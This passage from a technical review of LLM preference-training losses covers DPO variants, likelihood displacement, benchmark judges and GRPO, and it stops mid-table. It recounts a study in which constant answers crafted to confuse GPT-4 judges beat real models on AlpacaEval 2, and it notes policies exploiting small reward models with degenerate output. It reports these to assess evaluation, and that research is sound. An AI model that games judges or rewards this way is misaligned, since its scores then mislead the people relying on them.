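Tülu 3 is a documented case of a loss chosen through experiments, without a theorem to justify the choice. The origin of the loss is less clear. In a footnote, Lambert and colleagues credit the idea to the original DPO paper and the successful settings to Meng and colleagues, but in the caption of their results they credit Meng and colleagues with the method itself. These citations show that the team knew both papers, but not where the idea began. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) attributes the same formula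 to a different paper, by Ahrabian and colleagues.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (September 2024) claims to be the first work to propose and prove that DPO's training process is sensitive to length. Park and colleagues had demonstrated the effect six months earlier. The September paper also proposes a remedy, which shortened answers by 10% to 40%, but the simpler average was already available.

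Liquid AI, a company that builds small models, later used a more general version. Its *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of length-normalized losses that includes DPO as a special case, and cites Rafailov and colleagues for DPO. DPO itself therefore counts as a documented adoption. The division by length could have come from SimPO, Tülu 3 or Liquid AI's own trials, so it is safer to grade that part as a convergent choice.

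### Why DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response

Dividing by length doesn't fix the second fault, which researchers call likelihood displacement. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can improve while the preferred response loses probability, as long as the rejected response's probability falls by a larger factor. In the earlier three-response example, the preferred response fell from 45% to 7.5% under the distant policy, and the lost probability went to a response outside the pair.

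That explains why the loss permits the fall, but not why training causes it. According to *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin et al., 2024), it happens when the two responses are similar. An invented model with one adjustable weight, $w$, shows how. Each response's probability is determined by $w$ times a score for how strongly the response refuses a request. Labelers see two refusals and prefer the milder one.

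| Response | Refusal score | Probability at $w = 0$ | Probability at $w = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm refusal (rejected) | 3 | 33% | 2% |
| Mild refusal (chosen) | 2 | 33% | 5% |
| Compliance (not in the pair) | −1 | 33% | 94% |

The model can favor the mild refusal over the firm one only by making $w$ negative. With $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.31, but the probability of the chosen refusal falls nearly to zero and the model nearly always complies. A real network has many more weights for telling two refusals apart, but Razin and colleagues found this kind of reversal in practice. Training a model to refuse unsafe prompts could move probability from the preferred refusals to answers with the opposite meaning.

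The analysis led to a score that identifies the pairs responsible for the reversal, based on how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are. Removing those pairs prevented the reversal. The score was published in October 2024, after model builders had already begun to change the loss instead.

### Repairs that keep the chosen response likely

Pal and colleagues had described the fault in February 2024, in the paper that introduced DPO-Positive. According to Meng and colleagues, it hinders learning from math pairs in which the two responses are nearly identical and one token determines which is correct, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5." DPO-Positive adds a penalty, calibrated against the reference model, that keeps the chosen response's probability high.

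The other common repair is an imitation term, which trains the policy to reproduce the chosen response as it would a demonstration. Two ranking losses from 2023, RRHF and SLiC-HF, already had one. In April 2024, Pang and colleagues added it to DPO in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;-\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

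On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the chosen responses became less likely during ordinary DPO training but not when the extra term was added. Over several rounds, the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 55.6% to 81.6%. Training the model only to imitate the chosen solutions was not enough, because it also raised the probability of the rejected solutions, making them almost as likely as the chosen ones.

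Meng and colleagues also applied nine losses to Llama 3 8B Instruct, which initially scored 68.7% on the GSM8K math benchmark. Its score fell to between 64.6% and 67.4% with the four losses that include an imitation term, and to between 43.9% and 58.2% with the five that do not. There were exceptions with the Mistral base model, where RRHF scored only 4.8% despite its imitation term and one loss without such a term raised the score.

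A falling probability isn't always harmful. *AIPO* (2024) reports a variant of DPO whose performance improved while the chosen and rejected responses both became less likely, though the team then added an imitation term as a precaution. When Meng and colleagues added an imitation term to SimPO, the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. The term seems most useful where an answer has to match a correct solution closely, and it can reduce quality in open-ended chat.

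### A proof about the imitation term

In May 2024, Liu and colleagues gave the imitation term a theoretical justification in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024). In their setup, the learner chooses a policy and an adversary then chooses a reward function. The adversary tries to make the policy look worse than a baseline policy, but it pays for contradicting the comparisons, through the ordinary reward-model loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)$. With $y$ drawn from the policy and $y_0$ from the baseline, the learner maximizes

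$$\min_r \Big\{ \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r) \Big\}$$

where $\eta$ weights the first part against the second. This resembles the pessimism of Zhu and colleagues.

The imitation term follows from the algebra behind DPO, provided that the adversary can choose first without changing the result. For a fixed reward, the best policy earns $\beta \log Z(x)$ after paying the KL penalty. A baseline response has a reward of $\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_0) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $-\beta\,\ell_\pi(y_0)$, so apart from a constant the problem becomes

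$$\min_\pi \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y_0 \mid x)\big] \Big\}$$

If the baseline produces the chosen responses in the dataset, the second part is an imitation term. The term that engineers used to keep probabilities from falling therefore also guards against overoptimizing a reward that the data barely support. The proof does not cover the drop in chat quality that Meng and colleagues measured. Liu and colleagues were explaining an existing practice, since RRHF, SLiC-HF, and Pang and colleagues had all used the term before they published.

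### What Llama 3 and Bielik changed

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to DPO. The first added an imitation term to the loss, with a coefficient of 0.2. Meta credits the form of the term to Pang and colleagues, and cites both them and Pal and colleagues for the claim that it stops the chosen responses from losing probability. The public record has no clearer case of a developer adopting published research, in this case an experimental finding from three months earlier.

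The second change excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a response, from the loss. Meta's engineers made it after some DPO-trained models repeated the end of an answer or stopped abruptly, a fault they traced to these tokens. They hypothesized that because the tokens appear in both the preferred and the rejected response, training pushes the probability of the same token both up and down. A shared token directly after the prompt cancels out of the difference DPO computes between the two responses. The end marker doesn't cancel because it follows different text in each, so the hypothesis is plausible for that token.

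Bielik, a series of open models specializing in Polish, uses DPO-Positive. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026) reports training on more than 114,000 preference examples with DPO and DPO-Positive, and attributes the choice to good results with both methods in earlier Bielik models. *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization* (2026), on related models in the series, cites the paper by Pal and colleagues.

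APO-zero, a special case of LFM2's family of losses, protects the chosen response in another way. It passes each response's length-normalized reward through the logistic function before subtracting the rejected response's value from the chosen one's. Rewards of 1 and −1 then give a difference of 0.46, while −1 and −3 give only 0.22, although DPO's loss treats the two cases alike. The loss therefore falls more when the chosen response becomes more likely than when both responses become less likely.

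Researchers still combine these changes. *TELLER* (2026), a method for matching table entries to a knowledge base, divides by length and adds an imitation term, treating them as solutions to different problems. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the loss of Pang and colleagues because it beat ordinary DPO in the team's own tests.

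## The benchmarks and small models on which methods were compared, 2023 to 2026

Most of the evidence for SimPO, XPO and the other losses that followed DPO comes from experiments in which researchers train a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, or on new answers to its prompts, and have GPT-4 judge the model's chat answers. A laboratory that sees a 5-point gain reported from such an experiment has to decide whether the gain would hold in a much larger model trained on different data.

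### The standard academic test

Meng and colleagues describe the test in detail in the SimPO paper and encourage other researchers to adopt their settings. In one setting, they fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B models on about 200,000 sample conversations, then trained them on UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 preference pairs, as Hugging Face had done for Zephyr. In the other, they started from Mistral's and Meta's own instruction-tuned models. Each model wrote five answers to every prompt, and a small ranking model picked the best and the worst as a training pair. A single machine with eight GPUs was enough. Three benchmarks then supplied the scores:

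| Benchmark | Questions | What the judge does | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | Chooses between the model's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena-Hard | 500, mostly technical | Chooses between the model's answer and an older GPT-4's | GPT-4 Turbo |
| MT-Bench | 80 | Grades each answer from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo compares other models' answers with its own. GPT-4 also rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so when a model trained on that dataset, such as Tülu 2, scores high, it may partly be because it learned what GPT-4 rates highly.

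The three benchmarks also differ in how well they separate methods. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with nine different losses, the AlpacaEval 2 win rates ranged from 26.9% to 44.7%. The MT-Bench grades from GPT-4 Turbo ranged only from 6.7 to 7.0, and the starting model had already scored 6.9. The team thinks small differences on MT-Bench may be random because it has few questions. Arena-Hard doesn't correct for length, and CPO, a loss without a reference model, sometimes beat SimPO there with answers that were 50% longer on average.

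Meng and colleagues tuned every method separately, and they suspect that earlier papers had compared new losses with poorly tuned baselines. Of the seven alternatives to DPO they tested besides SimPO, only the length penalty of Park and colleagues beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2, in three of four settings and by at most 2.3 points. IPO, which has the clearer theoretical motivation, scored between 3.3 and 6.5 points below DPO in all four.

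SimPO beat DPO in every setting, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. Part of that lead may come from tuning, because the published search ranges contain 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and only 12 for DPO, and the best of 48 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 12. With 805 questions, sampling error is about 1.4 points at a win rate of 20%, so the larger search could explain perhaps 1 point of the lead. SLiC-HF had an even larger search range and still finished well behind DPO.

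### The length correction and the constant answer

The original AlpacaEval favored long answers, so a model could raise its score by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced the corrected win rate that most later papers report. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the correction fits a logistic regression for each model, which predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model, and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form,

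$$P(\text{judge prefers the model's answer}) = \sigma(a + b\,\Delta + c_x)$$

where $a$ is the model's quality, $\Delta$ is the difference in length and $c_x$ depends on the instruction. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta$ set to zero. Suppose that a model wins half its comparisons, and the regression attributes 0.8 of its log-odds to extra length. Without that 0.8, its win rate falls to 31%.

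The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the benchmark can rank models of widely different ability, but much weaker evidence that it can rank ten versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model that differ only in the loss function used to train them.

SimPO's best model did far better on AlpacaEval 2 than on Chatbot Arena. Meng and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B with SimPO and a stronger reward model, and it reached a corrected win rate of 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 55.0% for GPT-4 Turbo and 40.5% for Claude 3 Opus. On Chatbot Arena, it rose from 36th place to 25th, the highest of any model with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The public preferred it to the model it started from, so the training did improve it, but AlpacaEval 2 greatly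 exaggerated the improvement.

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested how badly such a score could mislead. They submitted "null models," programs that ignore the question and return the same text every time. Texts that simply urged the judge to choose them won less than 1% of the comparisons on AlpacaEval 2. A text built to confuse the judge did far better:

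| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the cheating text without seeing the benchmarks' questions. Its uncorrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was only 76.9%, so the length correction raised its score, because the text was short.

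This deliberate attack showed that a high win rate doesn't by itself mean the answers are useful. It gives no reason to think that anyone publishing a new loss had cheated, but training can exploit a judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it, as the growth in answer length had already shown.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

Comparing losses alone leaves out the other factors that affect a model. For *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison's team at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington changed one part of the recipe at a time, starting from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2. They averaged scores on 11 benchmarks covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. Before preference training, the model averaged 56.8.

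| What the team changed | Comparison | Effect on the average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst and best of 14 datasets, all with DPO | 51.5 against 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO and PPO on five datasets | PPO ahead by 0.7 |
| Reward model | 13 and 70 billion parameters | 62.2 against 62.8 |
| Training prompts | With and without extra math and coding prompts | 62.4 against 62.8 |

A range over 14 datasets will usually be wider than a difference between two algorithms, so comparing the two exaggerates the importance of data somewhat. But bad data could leave the model worse than it was before preference training. Training on Chatbot Arena votes lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. More data did not reliably help. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 pairs, gave almost the same average as Anthropic's dialogue data, with about 159,000. UltraFeedback gave the best average, particularly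 when the team used its separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness instead of its overall rating.

PPO's lead of 0.7 points is the average of larger differences in both directions. PPO was ahead by 2.9 points in coding and 2.3 in safety, and behind by 2.5 in truthfulness. A comparison on only one of these skills could have favored either method. With more PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept rising while scores for math and for following precise instructions fell. A team that used only AlpacaEval to decide when to stop would have trained too long.

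Tests of reward models were also poor predictors of results in PPO. When Ivison's team used reward models to pick the best of 16 answers, the 70-billion-parameter model raised the average score by 10.3 points and the 13-billion-parameter one by 5.8. When the team used them as the reward in PPO, the larger model raised the average by only 0.6 points more than the smaller one, and most of that difference came from math. The reward model with the highest score on RewardBench, a popular test of whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, produced one of the weaker policies.

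In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested which of 12 measurements of reward models that took little compute could predict what people preferred. They carried out full RLHF training with the reward models and had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the resulting models. Researchers who compare losses on AlpacaEval 2 need a similar check, in which they train a few of the candidates at full size and have people judge them.

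The choice of prompts had little effect on the average score but a large effect on one skill. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the training set of GSM8K, a math benchmark, the policy's accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 46% to 62%. The small effect on the average may not hold for other recipes. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, uses an existing reward model to score fresh answers from the policy, with a penalty for excessive length. The team tried prompts from the HelpSteer3 dataset, but the reward model could not score the answers reliably. The reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. The released model was trained on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data instead.

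### Seventeen algorithms at one model size

Spending more on computation removes some of these doubts. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs, which took over 30,000 hours on Google's TPU chips. For each algorithm, they tried three values of each of three settings, after consulting the people who had invented the method. All the policies were Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. One task was summarizing Reddit posts and the other was Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue. A 7-billion-parameter model then judged the trained policies against their starting models:

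| Algorithm | Win rate, summaries | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |

REINFORCE is a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992 that raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards, without PPO's clipping. It did as well as DPO on both tasks. IPO matched DPO on summaries but barely improved on the starting model in dialogue, so researchers could have supported either IPO or DPO by their choice of task.

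Although the study is large, each win rate comes from only 200 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points. That is too few prompts to distinguish GRPO, DPO and REINFORCE, but PPO's deficit on summaries is too large to be sampling error. Spangher and colleagues also put the judge's accuracy at 70%. A judge that made random mistakes on 30% of comparisons would give even a perfect model a 70% win rate. The observed rates of 69% and 75% suggest that the judge's mistakes are not random, and that some methods may benefit from them more than others.

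Spangher and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO, the opposite of what Ivison's team found, but the two studies did not compare the same things. Spangher's team ran DPO online, collecting new preferences during training, so it had the fresh samples that ordinary DPO lacks. Their reward models were also small, and some policies exploited them. One policy answered a request for a summary by repeating the same word fragment dozens of times.

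### Twenty losses on math problems

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Xiaoyi Li (2026) compared many losses at several model sizes without using a model as judge. Li trained Alibaba's instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on pairs of their own solutions to GSM8K problems, then measured the percentage of 1,319 test problems they answered correctly. This avoids the weaknesses of chat judges, but it measures a narrow skill.

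Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. DPO averaged 49.8%. The best alternative, at 53.9%, was ORPO, which combines imitation of the chosen response with a comparison of the odds of the two responses. SimPO came last with 38.2% and was the only loss that differed significantly from DPO. Li concludes that the choice of loss makes a difference of about 1 point and advises practitioners to use plain DPO, citing a 2018 study that found much the same for variants of generative adversarial networks.

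The advice fits the tuned comparison by Meng and colleagues, who also found that many variants had no advantage over DPO. The 1-point estimate does not fit Li's own results. Even without SimPO and the next-worst loss, the averages span 8 points. In Li's main comparison at the same size, DPO, IPO and KTO (a loss that uses single responses marked good or bad) differed by up to 3.2 points.

### No difference shown, and no difference

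Testing 19 alternatives against DPO at the usual 5% level would produce about one false positive on average, even if none of them differed from DPO. Li therefore divided the threshold by 19 and accepted only results with a p-value below 0.0026. ORPO's 4.1-point gain missed this threshold. Its p-value was 0.013, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 1.3% of the time if the two losses were equally good.

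The correction is strict, but on these figures ORPO's gain also isn't significant under a more lenient method (Benjamini-Hochberg), which limits the expected share of false discoveries. The main problem is that each loss was run only five times. DPO's accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across its five runs. If an alternative varied as much, its observed gain would have to be about 6 points to pass Li's threshold, and the test would miss a true 6-point gain about half the time. Li states that the design had an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point effect, which can't be right when a 4-point gain failed the test.

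An ordinary 95% confidence interval for ORPO's gain runs from about 1 to 7 points, which is probably too optimistic because ORPO was the best of 19, and chance usually inflates the top result. But the data are just as compatible with a useful improvement as with none. Li has shown that five runs were not enough to prove any loss better than DPO. Showing that the losses are equally good would require measuring each difference precisely enough to rule out a gain that matters.

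This would not be expensive. If the other losses vary from run to run about as much as DPO, 40 or so runs of each would be enough to estimate the difference in score between any two to within 1 point on these test problems. Comparing 20 losses would then take 800 runs. Li's 100 runs took about 30 GPU-hours, so 800 would take about 240, roughly the same as Li's entire study, which used 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705.

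DPO-Positive (DPOP) came second in the table. Like ORPO, it includes a term that keeps the chosen response likely. Meng and colleagues had found that losses with such a term usually did less damage to math scores. The agreement between the two studies is better evidence than either alone, although the result in one of them did not pass that study's own significance test.

Some of the results may also reflect how Li implemented the methods. Li programmed 51 algorithms in one framework, and several of the descriptions don't match the usual ones. EXO, for example, appears as "exponentiated gradient," while Spangher and colleagues describe it as exact preference optimization. Li set SimPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 and its margin $\gamma$ to 0.5. With these values, the chosen response reaches the margin only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected one's, which makes its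 typical token about 150 times as likely. Meng and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5, and their settings require a gap of 0.1 to 0.8, or a factor of about 2 at most. SimPO's last place at 1.5 billion parameters is therefore weak evidence against SimPO with the recommended settings.

According to Li, 12 of the 20 losses ended training with exactly the same loss value in all five runs, because a software fault gave every run the same order of data. Yet every method's accuracy varied between runs, even though Li generated answers without randomness. Identical training should have produced identical answers, so the standard deviations used in the significance tests may not reflect real differences between training runs.

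### SimPO's rise from last to first

Li's most striking result is that the ranking reverses with size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. If small-model rankings reverse this easily, a laboratory can ignore most published comparisons. But the reversal depends on how Li marked the answers. Strict marking accepts an answer only in the required format, whereas flexible marking looks for the number however the model presents it. In Li's original runs, the results were:

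| Method | 1.5B, strict | 1.5B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating reference solutions | 54.7% | 55.6% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.4% | 52.3% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.7% | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| DPO | 51.2% | 49.8% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 43.4% | 43.1% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

With flexible marking, SimPO moves only from fifth place to fourth, and DPO is best at 7 billion parameters. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal. Even with strict marking, SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at the larger size (26 of the 1,319 problems) could be due to chance.

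Another change in the ranking is better supported, because imitation was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters and the worst at 7 billion under both kinds of marking. A likely reason is that the imitation runs learned from GSM8K's reference solutions, while the other methods learned from the model's own solutions. A 7-billion-parameter model that already solves three quarters of the problems may have little to gain from copying the style of the reference solutions. If so, the ranking changed because those solutions were less useful to the larger model, and the change is little evidence about the losses.

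Li also changed the training method with model size, adjusting all the weights in models of up to 3 billion parameters but using low-rank adapters at 7 billion. These adapters leave the original weights alone and train small matrices added to them. To check whether the change in method caused the reversal, Li trained 3-billion-parameter models both ways and got almost the same scores.

That check is weak because Li used strict scores, which mostly measure formatting at 3 billion parameters. The starting model scored 62.9% with flexible marking and 10.7% with strict marking, so it often found the right number but presented it in the wrong form. Training also made these models less accurate, with flexible scores falling from 62.9% to between 41% and 44% under all three methods.

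The same fault in the data order affected the 7-billion-parameter models. Li did not repeat those runs after correcting it, so there is in effect only one run of each method. Two corrected DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a difference twice as large as SimPO's lead over DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, an online method beat DPO by 8.9 points, but Li ran no reinforcement learning above that size, so the study can't show whether the advantage holds in larger models.

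Li's finding about other tasks is more reliable. At 1.5 billion parameters, the five methods in the main comparison differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K, but the same trained models differed by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 0.5 points on three general reasoning benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the general reasoning scores differed by only 0.7 points. A large difference on the task that supplied the training data can therefore nearly disappear on a related task, even at the same model size.

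### Extrapolating to larger runs

Older evidence also shows that RLHF's effects change with scale. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a 2022 Anthropic study that applied RLHF to models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. RLHF lowered the small models' scores on standard language benchmarks but raised the scores of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models on nearly all of them. A researcher who tested only the small models would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable.

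The largest public study of extrapolation concerns reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, about 1,700 times as many as Li. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the accuracy of each recipe as a function of the computing power $C$ spent on it:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

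Here $R_0$ is the accuracy before training and $A$ is the ceiling that the recipe approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the recipe has made half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

The curve explains how a ranking can reverse without any mistake in the experiment. Suppose two hypothetical recipes both start at 30% accuracy, with $B = 1$. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 60% and reaches its halfway point after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the slow one has a ceiling of 70% and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to reach its halfway point.

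| GPU-hours | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 45% | 38% |
| 8,000 | 57% | 57% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 68% |

An academic group that stops at 1,000 GPU-hours finds the quick recipe 7 points better, but the other recipe is the better choice for a laboratory that uses 100,000.

Khatri and colleagues found that recipes differ in their ceilings, but that many common design choices, including how to average the loss and normalize the rewards, mainly changed how quickly a recipe approached its ceiling. For stable recipes, the team could forecast the accuracy of a single run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours from the early part of that run. Small experiments can therefore help predict the results of large ones, as long as researchers fit a whole curve instead of just comparing two final scores.

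Their recommended recipe uses a loss called CISPO, a relative of GRPO. In Li's experiments, CISPO was the worst method by far, with 0.15% accuracy at 0.5 billion parameters and 5% at 1.5 billion. Li calls this a pathological failure and reports that the KL divergence stopped being a valid number. Since the same loss worked for 100,000 GPU-hours in the other team's code but failed within hours in Li's, the implementation or settings probably caused the failure.

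The forecasts cover one recipe at a time and predict accuracy on problems like those in training, with correct answers as the reward. The study does not establish a ceiling for DPO or SimPO. Gao and colleagues had shown that in preference training the reward model's score can keep rising while the answers get worse, so a smooth curve of the measured reward would not guarantee better answers.

Small experiments have predicted some of the behavior of large models, and they are useful for exposing faults with a clear mechanism, such as DPO's tendency to lengthen answers or to make the chosen response less likely. Llama 3's imitation term addressed one such fault, though Pang and colleagues had tested the term on a model ten times the usual academic size. Small experiments can also identify data that damage a model. They are much less reliable for ranking losses whose scores differ by a few points,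 because the judge, the settings, the task and the random seed can each change the order.

A developer with its own data and computing power therefore had good reason to test published win rates before relying on them. The Tülu 3 team did so and found that SimPO's advantage over DPO disappeared.

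## The move to rewards that can be checked automatically, 2024 to 2025

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains the policy on responses it has just generated and sets the reward with an automatic check, typically 1 for a correct response and 0 for any other. A math problem usually has a single right answer, which a program can compare with the number at the end of the model's solution. A program can also check generated code by running it against tests. Chat benchmarks need a judge because an open question has no single right answer.

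The method became central with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Tülu 3, which appeared between them, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call large-scale RLVR the key driver of the advance in reasoning models. There is little public evidence about how o1 was trained. According to *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, OpenAI and DeepSeek both withheld important training details, and other teams struggled to reproduce their results.

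The most influential experiment was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first fine-tuning it on demonstrations. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's reasoning improved as its responses grew longer, and how it began to stop and reconsider its own steps.

### The GRPO update

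DeepSeek had published its algorithm almost a year before R1. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to get rid of PPO's value function. That network is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because it must predict the reward at every token while the reward model scores only the finished response. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

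$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If one of four responses is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all four are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

Every token in a response receives the same advantage. The policy then maximizes a clipped objective like PPO's:

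$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled the response, and $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens.

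DeepSeek took a 7-billion-parameter model that it had fine-tuned on math solutions and trained it further with GRPO on about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 responses to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The reward came from a learned reward model, which DeepSeek had trained on data labeled by checking answers. A builder can therefore use GRPO without verifiable rewards, or verifiable rewards without GRPO. Alibaba, for example, trained Qwen2.5 with GRPO and a reward model.

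### The return of REINFORCE

In the same month, February 2024, researchers at Cohere also concluded in *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) that language models don't need PPO's value function, and they questioned most of PPO's other parts. They used ordinary RLHF, with learned reward models, on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data.

PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how heavily it weights the value function's predictions against the reward a response actually received. Relying on the predictions reduces noise but introduces errors. The team found that PPO reached higher rewards the less it relied on them. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, since the clip affected less than 5% of the loss on average. REINFORCE's win rates were 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's across the models and datasets.

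They attribute the result to the starting model. Reinforcement learning in games and robotics usually begins with a random policy, which one bad update can ruin. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so large, destructive updates are rare. If this is right, PPO's cautious steps were designed for a problem that language-model training seldom has. The later comparison by Spangher and colleagues also placed REINFORCE ahead of PPO, but the size of the gap is less certain because PPO is notoriously sensitive to tuning.

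Ahmadian and colleagues recommend a version called REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which Kool and colleagues proposed in 2019. It compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others in its group. For rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the advantages are 1, −0.33, −0.33 and −0.33. GRPO differs mainly in that it divides by the standard deviation and keeps the clip. The clip had no effect in DeepSeek's math experiment, because the policy was updated only once per batch of samples and $\rho$ was therefore always 1.

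The GRPO and RLOO papers reached similar methods independently, since neither could have drawn on the other's published results. RLOO did reach builders' tools, and Lambert cites a 2024 Hugging Face guide to training with it. But GRPO became the standard starting point, and DeepSeek-R1's success did more to popularize it than a theoretical guarantee would have. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to that success and to the algorithm's efficiency.

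### Length and difficulty biases

GRPO's formula divides each response's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 200 tokens long and the other 2,000, each token of the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty. This favors longer responses among wrong answers. Among correct answers it favors shorter ones, because each of their tokens is reinforced more strongly.

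Liu and colleagues identified this bias in March 2025 by deriving the policy gradient and finding that it contains no division by length. They then examined five open-source implementations of PPO, including Hugging Face's TRL. All five divided by response length, although PPO's objective doesn't. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every training example has the same length.

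Their correction, called Dr. GRPO, divides by a constant instead. In training runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but under GRPO they kept growing after the rise slowed. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers were much shorter and accuracy was about the same. Some of the lengthening that people had attributed to emerging deeper reasoning may therefore have been an artifact of the loss. These experiments can't show how much of R1-Zero's lengthening was due to the loss, because R1-Zero is a far larger model. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found the same bias in separate experiments and traced much of it to training on incorrect responses.

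Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation, which changes how much each prompt counts. The table adds up the absolute advantages of 16 responses and expresses the total as a share of the total for a prompt that the model solves half the time:

| Correct responses out of 16 | With the division (GRPO) | Without it (Dr. GRPO) |
|---|---|---|
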